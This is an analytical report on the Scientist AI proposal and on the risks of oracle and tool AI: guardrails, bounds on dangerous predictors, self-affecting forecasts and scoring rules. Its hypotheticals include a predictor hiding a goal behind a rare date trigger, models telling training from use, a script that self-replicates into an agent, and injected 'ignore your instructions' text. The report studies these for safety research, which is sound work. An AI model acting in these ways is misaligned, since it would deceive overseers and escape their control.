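Scientist AI is the most detailed proposal for such a training method. The first version, from early 2025, had two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain a large body of data, and an inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to simple ones that fitted the data well. If an unstable additive and a damp solvent explained the battery maker's swollen cells equally well, an ordinary network might give one explanation with high confidence, while Scientist AI should give weight to both. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the ideal to the laws of physics, which predict what will happen without favoring any outcome.

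Statisticians call the ideal answer the Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement deserves given all the data and a stated set of initial assumptions, called the prior. Scientist AI's prior gives shorter explanations higher probability. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions this broad, but developers can still train a network towards it, because they can compare two theories without knowing about all the others. Suppose the damp-solvent theory starts out twice as probable as the additive theory, but the measured swelling is six times as likely under the additive theory. The additive theory should therefore end up three times as probable, and training can penalise the network whenever the ratio of its probabilities departs from three to one.

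The data and the prior therefore fix the right answer to every question before training starts, so the system has nothing to choose. But a real network will only approximate those answers, and its remaining errors could reflect a hidden goal. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues try to put an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous set of errors.

### From raw text to a guarded answer

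The process starts by rewriting the training data so that every statement in it is true. Much of what people write is false, but it is true that they wrote it, so Bengio and colleagues record ordinary text as a claim, with its source and date. They state as fact only direct measurements, the output of computations and proven statements.

| Source | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| A supplier's brochure | "The supplier's 2024 brochure stated that the additive prevents gas" |
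| A journal article | "The article's authors reported a life of 3,000 recharges" |
| A forum post that reads "Hello!" | "A forum user wrote 'Hello!'" |
| A sensor log | "Cell 14 swelled by 3 millimetres" |

A model that learns to continue brochures learns to write like a supplier, whereas Scientist AI has to explain why the supplier wrote that the additive prevents gas. A second trained model, the explainer, proposes possible causes, such as a warehouse full of unsold additive. It must always include the possibility that the claim is true, so the predictor has to assign that possibility a probability. Whether the additive prevents gas also has to fit with the journal article and the swelling of cell 14. Bengio and colleagues expect that having to fit many sources will keep the factual form tied to facts, even in fields where the dataset contains few direct measurements.

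The battery maker can then ask about the world rather than about what a chemist would say. She enters a statement, such as "this liquid will survive 3,000 recharges", along with the recipe and charging conditions, and the predictor returns a probability. It can estimate this directly or by working through hidden causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the explainer outputs a possible cause of failure, which is that the additive breaks down at the battery's working voltage. The predictor gives this a 30% chance. It gives the liquid a 5% chance of lasting if the additive breaks down and an 80% chance if it does not. The answer is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 80%, or 57.5%, and the battery maker can see which assumption to test first.

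To get a recipe rather than a probability, ordinary code would use a generator to produce candidate liquids and the predictor to score each one. LawZero says this division of labour allows creative thought without giving up safety.

Before the code releases an answer, a check called the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how probable some named harm is if people see the answer, and how probable it is if they don't. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand counts for far more than a rise from 50% to 51%. Suppose the harm is a toxic-gas accident, and the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by 1 or more. If releasing a recipe would raise the chance of an accident from 0.1% to 0.12%, the log-odds rise by 0.18 and the battery maker gets the recipe. If the chance would rise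 to 1%, the log-odds rise by 2.3 and she gets a notice that no prediction is available. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. When withholding has its own risks, as it might for a doctor with a dying patient, Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis.

The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so any plan spanning several answers would have to start over from the text of each question. The design also requires training the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model may already imitate human drives.

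### What training may not reward

Consequence-invariant training never favours a model because of the real, predicted or desired effects of people using its answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the procedure that updates the weights, and the choice between saved versions of the model.

| Use of information | Permitted? |
|---|---|
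| Score predictions against laboratory records in the fixed dataset | Yes |
| Keep the saved version with the smallest error on that dataset | Yes |
| Ask the model what would happen if it published a certain forecast | Yes |
| Add this year's battery failures to the dataset for next year's model | Yes, as ordinary records |
| Raise the model's score when batteries built on its advice last longer | No |
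| Keep the saved version whose forecasts proved most accurate in use | No |
| Lower the model's score when its answers would lead to harm | No |

The ban on choosing a version by its accuracy in use is there because such a choice can favor a model that influences what it predicts. Suppose the developer sends ten saved versions to ten factories for six months and keeps the one with the best forecasts of battery life. That version might have won because it models the chemistry well, or because its warnings led the factory to charge every cell gently at a constant temperature, which made the cells' lifetimes easy to predict. In the second case, the developer would have unintentionally selected a model for making the world more predictable. In Bengio's more alarming example, a model biases its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power, which would reduce its future errors. He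 wants to rule out anticipated feedback as well as real feedback, since a model that can foresee such effects could learn from them without interacting with anyone.

The design forbids training against harm because a model that learns to avoid some futures also learns to prefer others. Nobody can be sure exactly which preference it has learned. The design instead puts every preference about outcomes into the guardrail and the surrounding code, where people can read it.

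The rule would be hard for a commercial developer to follow. It also forbids using results from deployment to choose which future predictors to keep, and AI companies routinely keep the models that customers like and retire the ones they don't. A company could therefore follow the rule throughout its training code and still break it when deciding which models to keep offering.

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. Their definition uses relabellings of future events that leave the past and every starting probability unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for all future tosses of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike. A method that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would break this rule, because it would treat a predictor that brings about heads differently from its relabelled version, which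 brings about tails.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves one step left or right along a line, where the forecast itself affects the move. If the predictor gives a 60% chance of a step to the right, that becomes the true chance, as does any figure between 25% and 75%, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever making a wrong forecast. A predictor that steers towards position +5 from either side has a mirror image that steers towards −5. A consequence-invariant predictor has to be its own mirror image, so it can do neither. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own reflection. The protection therefore depends on whether a harmful outcome has enough equally probable counterparts, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how often real harms have them. They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a partly trained network makes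 uneven errors and will almost certainly not be symmetric itself.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training never rewards outcomes, it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. The predictor also makes the guardrail's estimates of harm, so a dangerous one would have to underestimate the harm either across many coordinated answers or by a very large amount. One of their examples is a system that gradually weakens people's ability to inspect it or shut it down.

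They sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, so that the predictors in one band are about equally accurate overall. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The proof is short. At any moment the network is in one of the bands. In each band, the dangerous share started at *R* or less and training has multiplied it by at most *C*, so it is now at most *C* × *R*. The average over all the bands is therefore also at most *C* × *R*.

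The limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor depends heavily on *C*. As an invented example, if *R* is 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) and training can raise the share a thousandfold, so that *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion). If *C* is 10¹¹, the limit rises to 0.1. The theorem holds in both cases, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly in practice.

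They do give reasons to expect a small *R*. Suppose a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, since real errors are not independent. Bengio makes a similar calculation about the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play finds a winning sequence of moves with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

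The Go example also shows why the rarity of dangerous predictors is not enough to rule them out. Programs that learn from the results of their own games regularly find rare winning lines, because winning raises their score. Accurate predictors are just as rare among random networks, and training finds those too. The argument therefore depends on whether anything in the training leads towards dangerous predictors in particular. Consequence-invariant training removes the most obvious signal that would do so. Accidental correlations remain, and Bengio and colleagues think that these would seldom lead training to such a small and specific set of predictors. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C* and does not show that *C* is small.

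LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but its main theorem does not establish that much. The theorem uses the same *R* for every band, so it does not show that a more accurate predictor is less likely to be dangerous. A separate result links accuracy to safety, but only in the limit of unlimited computing power, where the predictor matches the posterior and the premise about *C* is no longer needed.

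Even then, the honest predictor has to be safe behind its guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues state as an extra condition that developers must check for each system. Answers that are acceptable one at a time may together create a large risk. Fifty recipes that each raised the log-odds of an accident by 0.18 would all pass the battery maker's guardrail. If the increases added together, the total of 9 would raise a 0.1% risk to nearly 90%.

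### A case with 10,000 dimensions

An appendix to the safety case works out the rarity of dangerous predictors for an idealised shape. Picture each predictor as a point whose distance from the posterior represents its total error, with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. If every kind of error costs the same, the predictors in a narrow band lie on a sphere. Only *m* of the *d* dimensions matter for the harm in question, and a predictor counts as dangerous if the share of its squared error that falls in those dimensions reaches a threshold *v*. The average share is *b* = *m*/*d*. For a point picked at random, the chance of reaching a higher threshold *v* is at most

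exp{ −(*d*/2) × [ *v* ln(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*)) ] }

Another invented example has 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them relevant to harm, and a threshold of 0.05. The average share is 0.01, so a dangerous predictor needs five times the average share of error in the harmful dimensions. The square bracket comes to 0.0413 and the whole exponent to about −206, which gives a bound of about 10⁻⁹⁰. The bound is so small because random errors spread over this many dimensions almost never concentrate in the few that matter.

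The bound changes quickly with the inputs. With 400 harmful dimensions and the same threshold, it is about 0.002. With 500, the average predictor already reaches the threshold, so the formula gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues expect a real predictor to have an enormous number of dimensions, far more than any one harm involves, which would make the bound much smaller if the threshold stayed the same.

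A bigger problem is that a real band is unlikely to be a sphere. The loss is an average over training questions, and some errors hardly affect it. Suppose errors in the 100 harmful dimensions add only a hundredth as much to the loss as equally large errors elsewhere. Errors in those dimensions can then be ten times as large for the same increase in loss. If predictors are spread evenly once we rescale each error by its effect on the loss, the harmful dimensions would hold about half of the squared error on average, which is ten times the danger threshold. Nearly every predictor in the band would then be dangerous, and the 10⁻⁹⁰ figure would no longer apply.

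This could happen if the training questions hardly ever touched on toxic gas. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to questions about the harm, including every question whose answer could change the harm's probability. A battery maker might be able to list most of the questions that bear on a gas accident. It is hard to see how anyone would do the same for escape from human oversight, since almost any answer that people trust could contribute to it.

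Training could also eliminate the margin by raising the share of predictors that are dangerous. In the example with 100 harmful dimensions, the share would have to rise by a factor of about 10⁹⁰, whose natural logarithm is 206. Bengio and colleagues expect this logarithm to grow in proportion to the number of harmful dimensions, not the total number. Nobody knows the constant of proportionality, *C*, and in this example a value slightly above two would cancel the margin. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether, among predictors with equal loss, anything the training procedure can detect, such as the size of its next correction to the weights, helps to pick out the dangerous ones. If it does, *C* may be large.

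### Hidden optimisers and unspoken knowledge

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a network may learn to run its own search for a goal of its own, and this worry applies to predictors too. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the dangerous errors does not matter, because a hidden optimiser would still have to produce a long, coordinated series of underestimates, and the bound includes every predictor that does so. The optimiser would also gain nothing in training from manipulating future data, because the current run uses a fixed dataset.

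The reply covers a lot, but it depends heavily on *C* and on the choice of training questions. A network could answer honestly until some rare cue appeared, such as a question dated after 2035, and then understate harm from that point on. If training almost never included the cue, this behaviour would add almost nothing to the loss. The counting argument implies that few random networks behave this way, but it doesn't imply that training will avoid them.

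In another version of the worry, the posterior itself favors a theory that includes a scheming agent somewhere in the world, because that theory best explains the data. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor can describe such an agent without being one, just as a detective can describe a murderer. If the evidence supported the theory, the agent would appear in the explainer's proposals and the predictor's estimates of harm would go up, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

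A system may also contain information that it never states. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The predictor might have internal patterns that register the coming gas leak but be able to put only the film on the electrode into words. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by having the explainer state the hidden causes in ordinary language and using the predictor's probabilities for them in the final answer. A reason that sounded good but did not support the conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They acknowledge that this method cannot extract information that has no verbal form.

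Bengio argues that safety does not require a full solution. In the worst case, he says, the system would answer "unknown" to questions it could have answered, but people could trust its confident answers. The safety case defines failure more exactly, for example as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become rare as training goes on, but they assume that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. Overconfident answers may survive on unusual questions, and work on a novel electrolyte is likely to involve some.

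Bengio was asked which part of the programme might be hardest, and he named the meaning of the hidden statements. During training, "the film is stable" might gradually come to mean something else, such as whatever makes chemists write that the film is stable. He has arguments against this happening but cannot rule it out, and he suggests tests that compare the statements' meanings with those in an ordinary language model.

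### Sorting facts from claims

Every step after the first depends on separating measurements from claims, and nobody has published a working system that does this at the scale the design needs. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the separation but no finished algorithm.

The electrolyte example shows why sorting statements could be difficult. If the shape of the sample distorts a conductivity reading, "the instrument displayed this value" is true, but "the material has this conductivity" is false. A sorter that treated the second statement as a direct measurement would give the predictor an error labeled as a fact. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare mistakes will get through. They recommend checking data quality and having the system withhold more answers where the data look doubtful.

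Someone might also plant false data on purpose. When an audience member raised this, Bengio answered that doubtful material enters the data only as a claim with its source attached. A forged paper would then be evidence that somebody published it, and the system would have to weigh its content against other explanations. The same rule may help against hidden commands in documents, because the system would treat "ignore your instructions" as a record of what somebody wrote. The rule would not help if the attacker corrupted the sorter.

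The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a deeper objection, that nobody can learn causes from passive observation. If cells with a certain additive swell more often, the additive may cause the swelling, or factories may add it to cells that already tend to swell. To find out, somebody has to change the additive and see what happens. The objection would be decisive if the dataset contained only passive observations, but laboratory records include many deliberate changes, such as 20 cells with the additive and 20 otherwise identical cells without it. A predictor can learn from experiments that people have already run, and it can recommend new ones. It has to wait for somebody to run them, so it may fall behind systems that run their own experiments.

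The same post argues that training without human text would be very hard, but that training on it brings back the problem of a model that can play malicious characters. The proposed answer is contextualisation, which treats a character's threats as evidence about the character. Whether a large network would keep describing a character separate from playing one is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good enough Scientist AI could in principle reproduce an ordinary language model's word predictions, because it can estimate which word a given writer would use next. Anyone who asked for the characters could therefore still get them.

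### Does a classifier differ from an agent?

When the 2025 design came out, one critic doubted that the line between predictors and agents was as sharp as it suggested. The critic observed that a classifier trained to rate chess moves becomes a chess-playing agent as soon as people label its outputs "moves" instead of "ratings", with no change to the model. The critic also expected a powerful enough system to form hypotheses about itself. Any mismatch between its picture of the world and reality might then work like a lasting goal, even if the system had no hidden aims.

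A defender of the general approach replied that agents and oracles differ in what their outputs depend on. An agent selects outputs for their results, so it has to choose differently if people plan to react differently. An oracle that aims only at truth gives the same answer however people plan to use it, setting aside predictions that affect their own outcome. The defender described a spectrum of training methods, from a system that takes many actions per second for years and is scored on a company's share price to one that is scored only on its outputs, never on what they cause. The critic agreed that Scientist AI moved in the right direction along this spectrum, but expected the proposed protections to fail at superhuman levels of ability.

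Consequence-invariant training allows a more exact answer to the chess example. Suppose one classifier learns to rate moves from a fixed archive of old games, and another learns from the results of games played with its own ratings. They might give every move the same rating, but only the second was rewarded for winning. If some odd rating had confused opponents into losing, training would have reinforced that rating in the second classifier but not in the first. This difference concerns only what the classifiers learned, however, and a program that always plays the top-rated move from either one is still a chess player.

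### What the safety case leaves out and what LawZero has tested

The argument covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude people who misuse honest answers and agents built on top of the predictor. They also exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the theorem would not protect the battery maker from a recipe that gave off a deadly gas nobody had ever measured. Nor does it cover several predictors that interact, or a dataset chosen to steer the results. People still have to decide which events count as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call "an important and very difficult normative question".

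LawZero has substantial resources for turning the theory into a system. It began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. That article described the system as still under construction in November 2026. LawZero has also received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing power to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

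Published evidence is much more limited. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of a trained Scientist AI. Its one experimental paper examined ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read a chosen sentence, either by switching some off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had chosen. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from labelled examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

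That result makes the problem of hidden optimisers a little more pressing. Developers sometimes switch off a network's signals at random during training, a technique called dropout, but they normally don't do this when people use the finished model. A network that could detect dropout might therefore be able to tell training from use, which it would need to do to behave well only during training. The experiment does not show that any model does this, and it did not involve a predictor of the kind LawZero proposes.

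Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests of their assumptions. Researchers could train many predictors independently, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it, because shares of one in a million and one in a trillion would both look like zero in any feasible sample. Other tests would check whether the predictor still distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X" when the text is reworded or translated.

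A cheaper experiment would start from an existing language model and continue its training with the new objective and the sorted data. For the battery maker, researchers could give one copy this training and another copy ordinary training on human approval, then ask both about untested liquids. If the first copy's confidence matched later laboratory results better than the second's, and did not change with what the questioner hoped to hear, that would be the first direct evidence that the method works. The experiment would not show whether the method also works in a predictor trained from scratch or in a much more capable one.

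## Can an answer be dangerous if the system that gives it wants nothing?

Suppose a perfect training method gives the battery maker an oracle with no goals. It never distorts an answer to please her or to keep itself running. She no longer has to worry that it will lie to her, but an honest answer can still lead her to do something harmful.

### The highest-scoring answer

Karnofsky's tool, modelled on Google Maps, would score every possible action and report the best one. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that no program could check every action, and that even Google Maps uses shortcuts instead of checking every route. On a harder problem, the answer would depend on both the scoring rule and which ideas the shortcuts made easy to find, so nobody could tell from the scoring rule alone what kind of answer the tool would give.

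Yudkowsky also thought that reporting the answer was harder than it looked. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. To explain the move, a program has to pick a few facts from the tree, and its designer needs a rule for picking them. If the rule rewards giving the user accurate beliefs, the program has to predict how each possible explanation would change those beliefs. If it rewards good results, a false explanation may score higher than a true one.

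He borrowed an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was correct, so the answer scores very well.

A similar problem could arise if the battery maker asked for the cheapest way to stop her batteries catching fire. The program might report that no affordable liquid will ever pass her tests, and the fires would stop because she closed the factory. To avoid this, she should ask about liquids rather than fires, and the developer should score each claim against laboratory records rather than against what she does after reading it. Ordinary code could also print the same table of predicted properties for every candidate, so that the wording isn't selected for its effect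 on her. Yudkowsky's example is therefore a serious objection to scoring explanations by their results, but a much weaker one to a predictor trained on fixed records.

Even if explanations were scored better, the winning liquid could still give off a poisonous gas unless she set a limit on toxic gases. She would need another limit for each other hazard.

A search for the highest score also favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true quality of the candidate liquids and the simulation's errors follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring liquid out of 100 will have an average simulated score of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only 1.8. For the top scorer out of 10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The longer search finds a better liquid but also overstates its quality by more. If the simulation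 occasionally makes enormous errors, nearly all of the winner's score may come from one of them.

The battery maker can reduce this problem by checking the leading candidates with a simulation that the search did not use. She can also ask for twenty liquids that meet every requirement and start with those most like liquids already in use. She gives up some performance this way but stays closer to chemistry that people understand.

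### Plans that put the AI in charge

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 paper on oracles, imagines people asking a tool AI for the best way to reach some goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone on the staff. He expects the same kind of bad plan to keep ranking first, because he argues that the best way to reach almost any goal is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could have people consult the AI so often, and follow its advice so closely, that it is effectively in charge.

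Armstrong's argument applies if the battery maker asks for the fastest way to bring a battery that does not burn to market. But handing control to an AI might save little time. If the project takes three rounds of 125-day tests, and people need ten days per round to read the results and mix new liquids, the whole project takes 405 days. An AI in charge of a robot laboratory could save at most 30 days, or 7%. A program that simply ranks plans by speed would still put the plan with the AI in charge first, but the battery maker would lose little by ruling it out.

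Armstrong adds that the tool might be motivated to conceal what its plan would do, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. An oracle without goals has no such preferences, so it would list "let the AI run the laboratory" among the options, and she could decline. She is in more danger from a plan so complicated that nobody notices it would let the AI run the laboratory.

One commenter replied that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that an instruction to "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains. That is true, but the battery maker can limit the contents too. If she asks for a liquid, the answer is a list of ingredients, which can't put anyone in charge. If she needs a project plan, she can specify which people and machines it may use and exclude the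 AI.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about how limiting an AI to answering questions might fail. A researcher has built a text predictor that has no wants and can't think more than about ten seconds ahead. Asked for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it recommends buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. The model writes this script because a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question, not because it wants to become an agent.

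In the story's true ending, the researcher reads the script and doesn't run it. The essay also describes what might have happened if the researcher had run it. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, copies of the model improve the script, add a shared memory and shut down less efficient copies, until together they form a powerful agent that pursues paperclips. If the researcher forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling another model. If the researcher asks only for advice about a factory, it invents self-replicating machines that would kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. The title compares optimality, meaning very good answers to very broad questions, to a tiger, and agents to the teeth it happens to use.

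One commenter complained that this was more of a story than an argument. The worst case does assume a lot, since ten-second ideas would have to add up to an intelligence explosion without anyone shutting the system down. But the first part is believable. If the battery maker asked for the best way to find an electrolyte by next year, a script that calls the model, orders chemicals and controls a robot would be a sensible reply.

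Another commenter pointed out that most extremely precise answers are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous equipment, but the result is only a number on paper. The essay's author replied that such an answer is safe because its domain leaves so little room for anything else. This suggests that the battery maker should make the form of the answer as narrow as her purpose allows. For example, code that accepts only ingredients and proportions would reject a script if the model wrote one.

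The rule's drawback is that broad questions are often the valuable ones. It also doesn't protect against extreme answers within a narrow domain. A request for the battery that stores the most energy per kilogram pushes the search towards materials that release energy violently. A request for 20% more than the current battery stores, with a limit on how fast a damaged cell may heat up, makes the search much less likely to select such materials.

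### The question nobody asked

All these precautions require the battery maker to know what to worry about. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works, he publishes it, and the world gets clean power. But he never asked whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. If he had, the model's answer would have been yes. By the time somebody works this out, the plans have spread too widely to be taken back.

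A model trained on human writing might be more likely to make this omission. One commenter supposed that 99% of the people who could invent such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1% would publish. A model that continues a text beginning "To make a fusion reactor" would then imitate the people who had not noticed. Scientist AI would avoid this particular problem because it estimates whether statements are true instead of continuing documents, but someone would still have to ask it about bombs to learn of the danger.

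The example is far-fetched as physics, as commenters pointed out. One noted that a truck driver had built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources, and that a real bomber would also need to obtain the materials and hide the work. But someone could also fail to ask about a danger in an ordinary product. The battery maker might ask about fire, cost and lifetime, but not whether one of her ingredients would let people make a poison from something sold in shops.

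Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. He compares tool AI to a table saw. Some saws stop when the blade touches skin, so their designers had to think of the danger only once, while the user of an ordinary saw has to be careful with every cut. Everyone can see what a blade might do, but people will want AI most for problems that are too complicated for them to understand, where they are least likely to know the dangers.

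A critic in the comments replied that people become more careful with experience, and that accident rates have probably fallen for centuries. If the rate falls fast enough, the total number of accidents stays small even if people use the technology forever. Suppose that one new design in 1,000 has a disastrous flaw that nobody asks about. After 5,000 designs, the chance of a disaster is over 99%. If the rate instead halves with every 500 designs, the chance never rises above about 51%. That is much lower, but still far too high if the disaster is a bomb in every garage. The critic's argument is stronger for mistakes that people survive and learn from.

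Developers can do part of this job. Ordinary code could add a fixed set of questions to every request for a design, such as what the product gives off when it burns, what else someone could make from it, and who would be hurt if a million people owned one. It could also ask the oracle which further questions a careful expert would raise. An oracle with no goals has no reason to leave anything off that list, whereas a system with an agenda might. Another commenter proposed that the system should keep talking to the user until it was confident that she understood and accepted the consequences. That might protect her from surprises, but she could still accept a risk on her neighbours' behalf.

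### What people can check

The damage a bad answer does depends on whether anyone can catch it. A proof written in Lean is close to ideal because a program checks each step against fixed rules. The check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician, an honest oracle or a hostile system. Readers mainly have to make sure that the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, matches the theorem they care about.

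An engineering design has no such checker, because the claim that matters is open-ended. A laboratory can test in an afternoon whether a liquid conducts well at −20°C. The claim that the liquid will do no serious harm covers every use, accident and chemical reaction that might involve it, but tests only cover the dangers somebody thought to test for.

Rare failures are hard to find even when people know what to look for. If the battery maker abuses 40 cells and none of them catches fire, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 7%. She would have to test about three million cells without a fire to show, by testing alone, that fewer than one in a million will burn. Chemists can do better if they understand why the liquid resists fire, and an oracle that explains the mechanism gives them something to test. But the more the design depends on ideas that are new to them,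 the more of the explanation they have to take on trust.

In 2012, Yudkowsky gave the example of a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer. He wrote that people could not even verify that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins well enough to provide a separate check, but people still have to test the protein in patients to find out whether it cures anything.

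Checking an answer is more reliable when the system that gave it has no goals. A hostile designer would put a flaw where the tests were weakest, but an accidental flaw could be anywhere, so ordinary tests have a fair chance of finding it. The battery maker loses some of this advantage if she keeps sending back failed designs, because that selects for flaws her tests miss. She should therefore hold back a few tests and use them only on the final candidate.

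### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some answers cannot be checked against an independent fact, because publishing them changes the fact. This report calls them self-affecting predictions.

Suppose everyone trusts an oracle's forecasts about a bank. If it announces a low risk of failure, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 5%. If it announces a high risk, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would therefore both be accurate, but their average penalties under the −log *p* scoring rule differ.

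| Announced risk | True risk after the announcement | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

The second forecast has a lower penalty because it makes the future more certain. If developers try out many versions of an oracle and keep those that receive the lowest penalties when used, they will favour versions that cause banks to fail by predicting failure. None of those versions needs to want a bank to fail, or to know anything about the scoring. Training an oracle only on fixed past records does not favour versions that ruin banks or versions that save them.

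*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that scoring on real outcomes can also make forecasts inaccurate. In its bank example, the risk of a run changes smoothly with the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the risk they produce. But under the −log *p* penalty, the paper's formula gives the lowest average penalty to a forecast of about 97%, which leads to a run with a probability of about 94%. The forecaster exaggerates because a higher forecast causes a little more panic and makes the outcome more certain, which lowers the average penalty by more than the slight inaccuracy raises it.

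They prove that this is the normal case. Under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the true probability exactly, unless the forecast is complete certainty. They also limit how large the error can be:

distance between forecast and true probabilities ≤ *L*<sub>f</sub> × *L*<sub>G</sub> / γ

Here *L*<sub>f</sub> measures how strongly the forecast moves the true probabilities, *L*<sub>G</sub> measures how much the scoring rule can reward a more certain world, and γ measures how sharply the rule penalizes inaccuracy. If a forecast has little influence, the error is small. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that make the error as small as they like, provided the influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In their simulations with another standard rule, errors of more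 than 5 to 10% were common.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise finds that standard scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposes a simple class of rules that relies on audits. Such audits suit questions with documentary records. For instance, if someone suspects a financial institution of misreporting a key figure, investigators could demand its documents.

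Repeated retraining can make forecasts accurate but leave them dangerous. A developer might fit each new forecast to whatever happened after the last one, without accounting for the last forecast's effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to forecasts that come true, or nearly so. In the example with two accurate forecasts, retraining will settle on 5% if the first forecast is low and on 99% if it is high. Either way the forecasts will have an excellent record of accuracy, but the 99% forecast will be causing bank failures.

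### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. Now and then, at random, a program hides the answer, waits to see what happens and scores the forecast automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. Its reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity it predicts, *S* is an ordinary scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people read it. A hidden answer cannot frighten any depositors, so the oracle scores best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees its forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of causes. The answer people read still affects the world, but that world no longer affects the reward, so the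 oracle has nothing to gain by influencing it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this method for a much more dangerous system than an oracle without goals. They assumed an extremely intelligent system that would do anything for reward, including persuading people to release it from confinement. The method is also useful for a system without goals, because it stops training from favouring manipulative answers.

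One test of the idea used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network had learned to predict what profits would be if no forecast were published.

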